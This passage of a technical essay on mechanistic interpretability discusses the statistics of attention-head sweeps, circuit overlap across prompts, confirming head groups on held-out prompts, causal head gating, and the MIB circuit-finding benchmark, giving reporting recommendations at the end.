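Xu and colleagues don't specify whether they flipped the sign of each prompt's effect or of each head's average. If they flipped the averages, no head could exceed the 95th percentile. The head with the largest absolute average would have a positive sign in half of all rounds, so the 95th percentile would equal that average. They found significant heads, so they presumably flipped each prompt's effect.

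The test compares raw average effects, so a few heads with highly variable effects can raise the threshold so much that the test misses a head with a small but consistent effect. Dividing each average by its standard error first would avoid this. The test also selects only positive effects, so finding heads like the Negative Name Movers would require a second test for negative effects.

A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected heads. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/1,024, and selects the first k heads. If the 40th p-value is 0.0019 and no later one qualifies, the procedure selects 40 heads, because 0.05 × 40/1,024 is 0.00195. If the tests are independent or positively related, on average at most 5% of the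 selected heads are false positives. This is suitable for a shortlist for further testing, but claims about individual heads require Bonferroni or the maximum statistic.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to 18 tests, covering three interventions in each of six models. Fourteen remain significant, including all six patching experiments. Such a correction covers only the tests it includes, so researchers who have already searched thousands of heads on the same prompts have to correct for that search too or use new prompts.

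Naming the heads before the experiment avoids most of the problem. In *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of video-language models, two heads named in advance ranked first and second among the 32 heads in their layer. There are 496 ways to choose two heads from 32, so a random ranking would put these two first and second with probability 1/496, or about 0.002.

### Different prompts, different components

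A significant effect can still depend on how the researcher sampled or worded the prompts. Most studies of this dependence examine circuits made of edges, which are connections from one component's output to a later component's input. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but about 32,500 edges. Researchers usually measure the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges across both circuits. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33.

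Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, varied the search itself on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. One of their methods removes edges one at a time if the output barely changes without them, and they changed only the order in which it visited the heads within a layer. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a task in which five Pythia models copy a token from earlier in a random sequence. They extracted 75 circuits, using either common or rare tokens. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single sentences written from different templates. These are some of the overlaps:

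| Study | What changed | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | order of visiting heads | 174 edges in every circuit, 608 in at least one |
| Chen and colleagues | random starting point, 20 searches | 20 edges in every circuit, 6,560 in at least one |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | new tokens of similar frequency | average index of 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the model |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | tokens of different frequency | average index of 0.37 to 0.76 |
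| Wu and colleagues | sentence template | almost none between two groups of templates |

The 20 searches agree far more than they would by chance, though too little to treat any one circuit as definitive. If each search had picked its edges at random, the circuits would together have covered about 15,000 edges instead of 6,560, and no edge would have appeared in all of them. Counting only the edges found in all 20 circuits understates this agreement, because an edge that each search had a 90% chance of finding would appear in all 20 only 12% of the time.

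Some instability comes from the scoring method. The usual gradient method averages the slope along a path between two inputs. Wu and colleagues instead weighted each slope by how far the activation moved at that step. They compared the circuits found from four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from a set of about 10,000, and the circuits overlapped as much as with the usual method or more. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes formal guarantees that a circuit is stable when the dataset changes. *Beyond Patching* averages gradients over paraphrases of each prompt, which reduces the influence of wording but assumes that the model processes the paraphrases in the same way.

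Rankings of heads can be fairly stable when the number of examples in the prompt changes. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* compared the top five heads of each kind before and after changing that number by one step. In Gemma 2-2B, four or five of the top five stayed the same for symbolic induction heads and for retrieval heads, and three to five did for symbol abstraction heads, which have weaker effects. The ranking in Qwen 3-4B was less stable across the whole range of example counts. Only one symbolic induction head stayed in the top five throughout, although four stayed in the top ten.

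The exact order among similar heads is mostly noise. If two heads have true effects of 0.30 and 0.28, each measured with an independent standard error of 0.05, they will be in the wrong order in about 39% of samples. This is another reason not to rely on a rank correlation over all heads. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared gradient estimates with exact patching in Llama-3.1-70B. The rank correlation was only 0.60, but the two methods shared 19 of their top 20 heads.

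### One mechanism or several

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several mechanisms for the same task. They added a penalty for reusing edges and found two circuits that each answered every Mary and John prompt correctly but shared only 96 of their 2,351 edges. They argue that neither circuit is a backup, because both are present in the ordinary model and become active without damage elsewhere.

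Their test replaces everything outside the circuit with zero, so it shows what a circuit can do in isolation, which can differ from what the same components do in the intact model. The smallest circuit they found has three edges and is right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first feed-forward layer to the value input of head 10.7, and from there to the output.

Head 10.7 is a Negative Name Mover, which normally lowers the logit of the correct name. In the isolated circuit, its query and key inputs are zero, so it attends equally to every position. If it lowers the logit of each name it attends to, it will lower the repeated name's logit about twice as much, leaving the other name with the higher logit. That would solve the task without the steps that Wang and colleagues found in the intact model.

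Bayat Makou and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for the copying task by testing each circuit on the other circuits' prompts. They started with the edges common to all conditions and added edges that the search had selected for only one range of token frequencies. The added edges raised accuracy on other ranges 81–97% as much as on their own range. In all but the smallest model, edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

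Wu and colleagues argue that different templates activate different circuits, and that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because there are endless templates. Their evidence is mainly low overlap between circuits, but the copying experiment shows that low overlap isn't enough to establish different mechanisms. They also report that one circuit, chosen to promote plural verbs in one sentence, promoted singular verbs in another. The copying experiment changed the tokens but not the form of the prompt, so it doesn't rule out differences between templates.

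The best evidence supports a single mechanism for copying common and rare tokens, but does not settle whether the same mechanism handles rephrased prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) notes that one circuit can match the model's behaviour well while combining distinct mechanisms. It groups examples by how the model seems to process them before averaging their scores. The equivalent for a sweep over heads is to compute PIE and TIE separately for each template, then test the heads selected on one template by patching them in prompts from another.

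### Confirming a group of heads on new prompts

The prompts used to select heads give a biased estimate of those heads' effects, because selection favours heads that happened to score high on them. Confirming the effects requires new prompts, ideally with new names and at least one new template. The researcher must also fix the number of heads before looking at the results. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) does this in three models that report where researchers have injected an artificial signal. It selected a group of 32 heads on validation data, using one set of answer labels, then patched them on held-out trials. Patching increased the reports in one direction and suppressed them in the other. The study used the same heads for five other sets of labels.

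The confirmation should compare the effect of patching the selected heads together, the sum of their individual effects on the same prompts, and the effect of patching random heads from the same layers. Suppose five heads have TIEs that sum to 1.4. If patching them together has an effect of 2.3 or 0.8, interactions between the heads make the sum a poor prediction of their joint effect.

Random heads should come from the same layers as the selected heads because the effect of a patch can depend on its depth. Using more random groups allows a smaller p-value. If the selected group beats all the random groups, the p-value is 1/20 with 19 groups and 1/100 with 99. Every circuit of Bayat Makou and colleagues beat 100 random sets with the same number of edges, but this was an easy comparison. They drew the random edges from the whole model without requiring them to connect, and scattered edges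 rarely form a complete path from input to output.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* shows how such controls can narrow the explanation. Patching 16 of Gemma's 208 heads from prompts with ten examples into prompts with none raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on the ABA pattern and from 8% to 73% on ABB. Patching random heads outside the group gave less than 1% on ABA. Patching only the nine retrieval heads gave 18%, so the group did more than insert an answer that the retrieval heads already carried.

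This experiment denoises the group, so it tests sufficiency. Noising the same heads together would test necessity. A stricter test of sufficiency keeps the selected heads at their clean values and replaces the outputs of all the others. The selected heads may fail this test because they depend on heads with small individual effects.

Xu and colleagues tested whether a subspace, a set of directions in the residual stream, was necessary and sufficient for performance. In Llama-3.1 70B, removing the subspace hurt performance much more than removing random directions, and keeping only the subspace preserved performance through most layers. In Qwen2.5 3B, however, random subspaces of the same size often had effects at least as large. Without that control, the Qwen results could have looked like evidence for the selected subspace.

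A group patch also covers every route out of the selected heads. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept all outgoing connections of a circuit's components instead of only the selected edges, apparent accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points. A successful group patch therefore supports a claim about the group of heads, but not about particular routes between them.

### Fitting a gate for every head

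Sweeps measure heads one at a time. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, instead fit weights for all heads jointly. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, leave the model's own weights unchanged, and adjust the gates to maximise the log-probability of the correct text. They do this first without a penalty and then twice more from the same starting point, once with a small push towards 1 and once with a small push towards 0:

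| Type of head | Gate when pushed towards 1 | Gate when pushed towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the task | high | high |
| Hurts the task | low | low |
| Makes little difference | high | low |

The method needs no prompt pairs, works on answers of any length and takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. But closing a gate, like zeroing a head, also removes constant contributions. The result can't show what information a head carries.

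Nam and colleagues fitted the gates ten times with different random seeds, on three tasks in each of four Llama 3 models. Across all tasks, 84% of heads helped or hurt in at least one fit, using a cutoff of 0.5. On grammar, about 70% of heads helped in at least one fit, but about 1% helped in all ten. On mathematics, 18–38% helped in every fit. They take this as evidence that many different groups of heads are sufficient for a task, so a head's role depends on which others are active.

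"At least once" and "every time" are extreme criteria. On grammar, a typical fit marks 25.6% of heads as helpful. Random selection at that rate would mark about 95% of heads as helpful at least once in ten fits, and almost none every time. The fits therefore partly agree, and a more useful score would be the share of fits that mark a head as helpful.

Nam and colleagues also repeated two earlier patching experiments, on function vectors and on the ABA and ABB patterns. The heads that patching identified had significantly higher gate scores than the rest. This is a weak check on any single head, because the comparison used each head's highest score from 10 or 20 fits, and in the same model 68–74% of heads reached the cutoff at least once in ten fits on the main tasks.

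A contrastive version fits the gates so that the model fails when examples define the task but succeeds when an instruction does, or the reverse. Nam and colleagues fitted these gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth, pluralization. Suppressing the response to instructions cut accuracy on instruction prompts from 98% to 0% and left accuracy on example prompts at 92%. Suppressing the response to examples was less selective, cutting accuracy to 0% on example prompts and 21% on instruction prompts.

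Gate fits provide a cross-check on a sweep. A head with a large PIE or TIE that is also helpful in most fits is a strong candidate for further study. If its gate closes in some fits without hurting performance, other heads can probably replace it.

### What a benchmark can certify

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, present the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding circuits on four tasks. To score a method, they build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. For each size, they replace everything outside the circuit with its values on a counterfactual prompt and compute

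f = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

where each term is a logit difference. One score is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, which rewards circuits that perform well. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which rewards circuits that match the model, including its harmful components. Random circuits get about 0.7 on the second score, and the best methods come close to the ideal of 0. A private test set, which for the Mary and John task contains unseen names, makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

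Exact patching of single edges scored 0.02 (lower is better) on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where a gradient method scored 0.01. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for exact patching, which is slow, and that effects measured separately may not predict what happens when many edges change together. In a model that the benchmark trains to contain a known circuit, exact patching ranked an edge in the circuit above one outside it only 28% of the time, which is worse than random scoring.

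A good score is evidence that a method finds groups of components that reproduce the model's behaviour on these tasks with these counterfactuals. It doesn't prove that a ranking of heads in another model or on another task is correct, or that a circuit is the only one. Only one model, which was specially trained, has a known circuit. The scoring also favours edges over whole heads, because including a head counts as including all its outgoing edges. A researcher who uses a high-scoring method still has to confirm the heads it selects.

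### What to report

A paper that reports a head's effect should state:

- the exact model, the head's number, and the layer and token position of the patch
- examples of both prompts, the number of pairs and templates, and the share of pairs that any filter removed
- the replacement value, and whether the effects come from exact patches or gradient estimates
- the outcome measure and its unpatched value on each prompt
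- the average PIE, TIE and total effect in the same units, with confidence intervals
- how many heads the researchers tested and how they corrected for this
- how many of the top heads stayed the same with new prompts and templates
- the joint effect of the selected heads on held-out prompts in both directions, compared with the sum of their single effects and with random heads from the same layers
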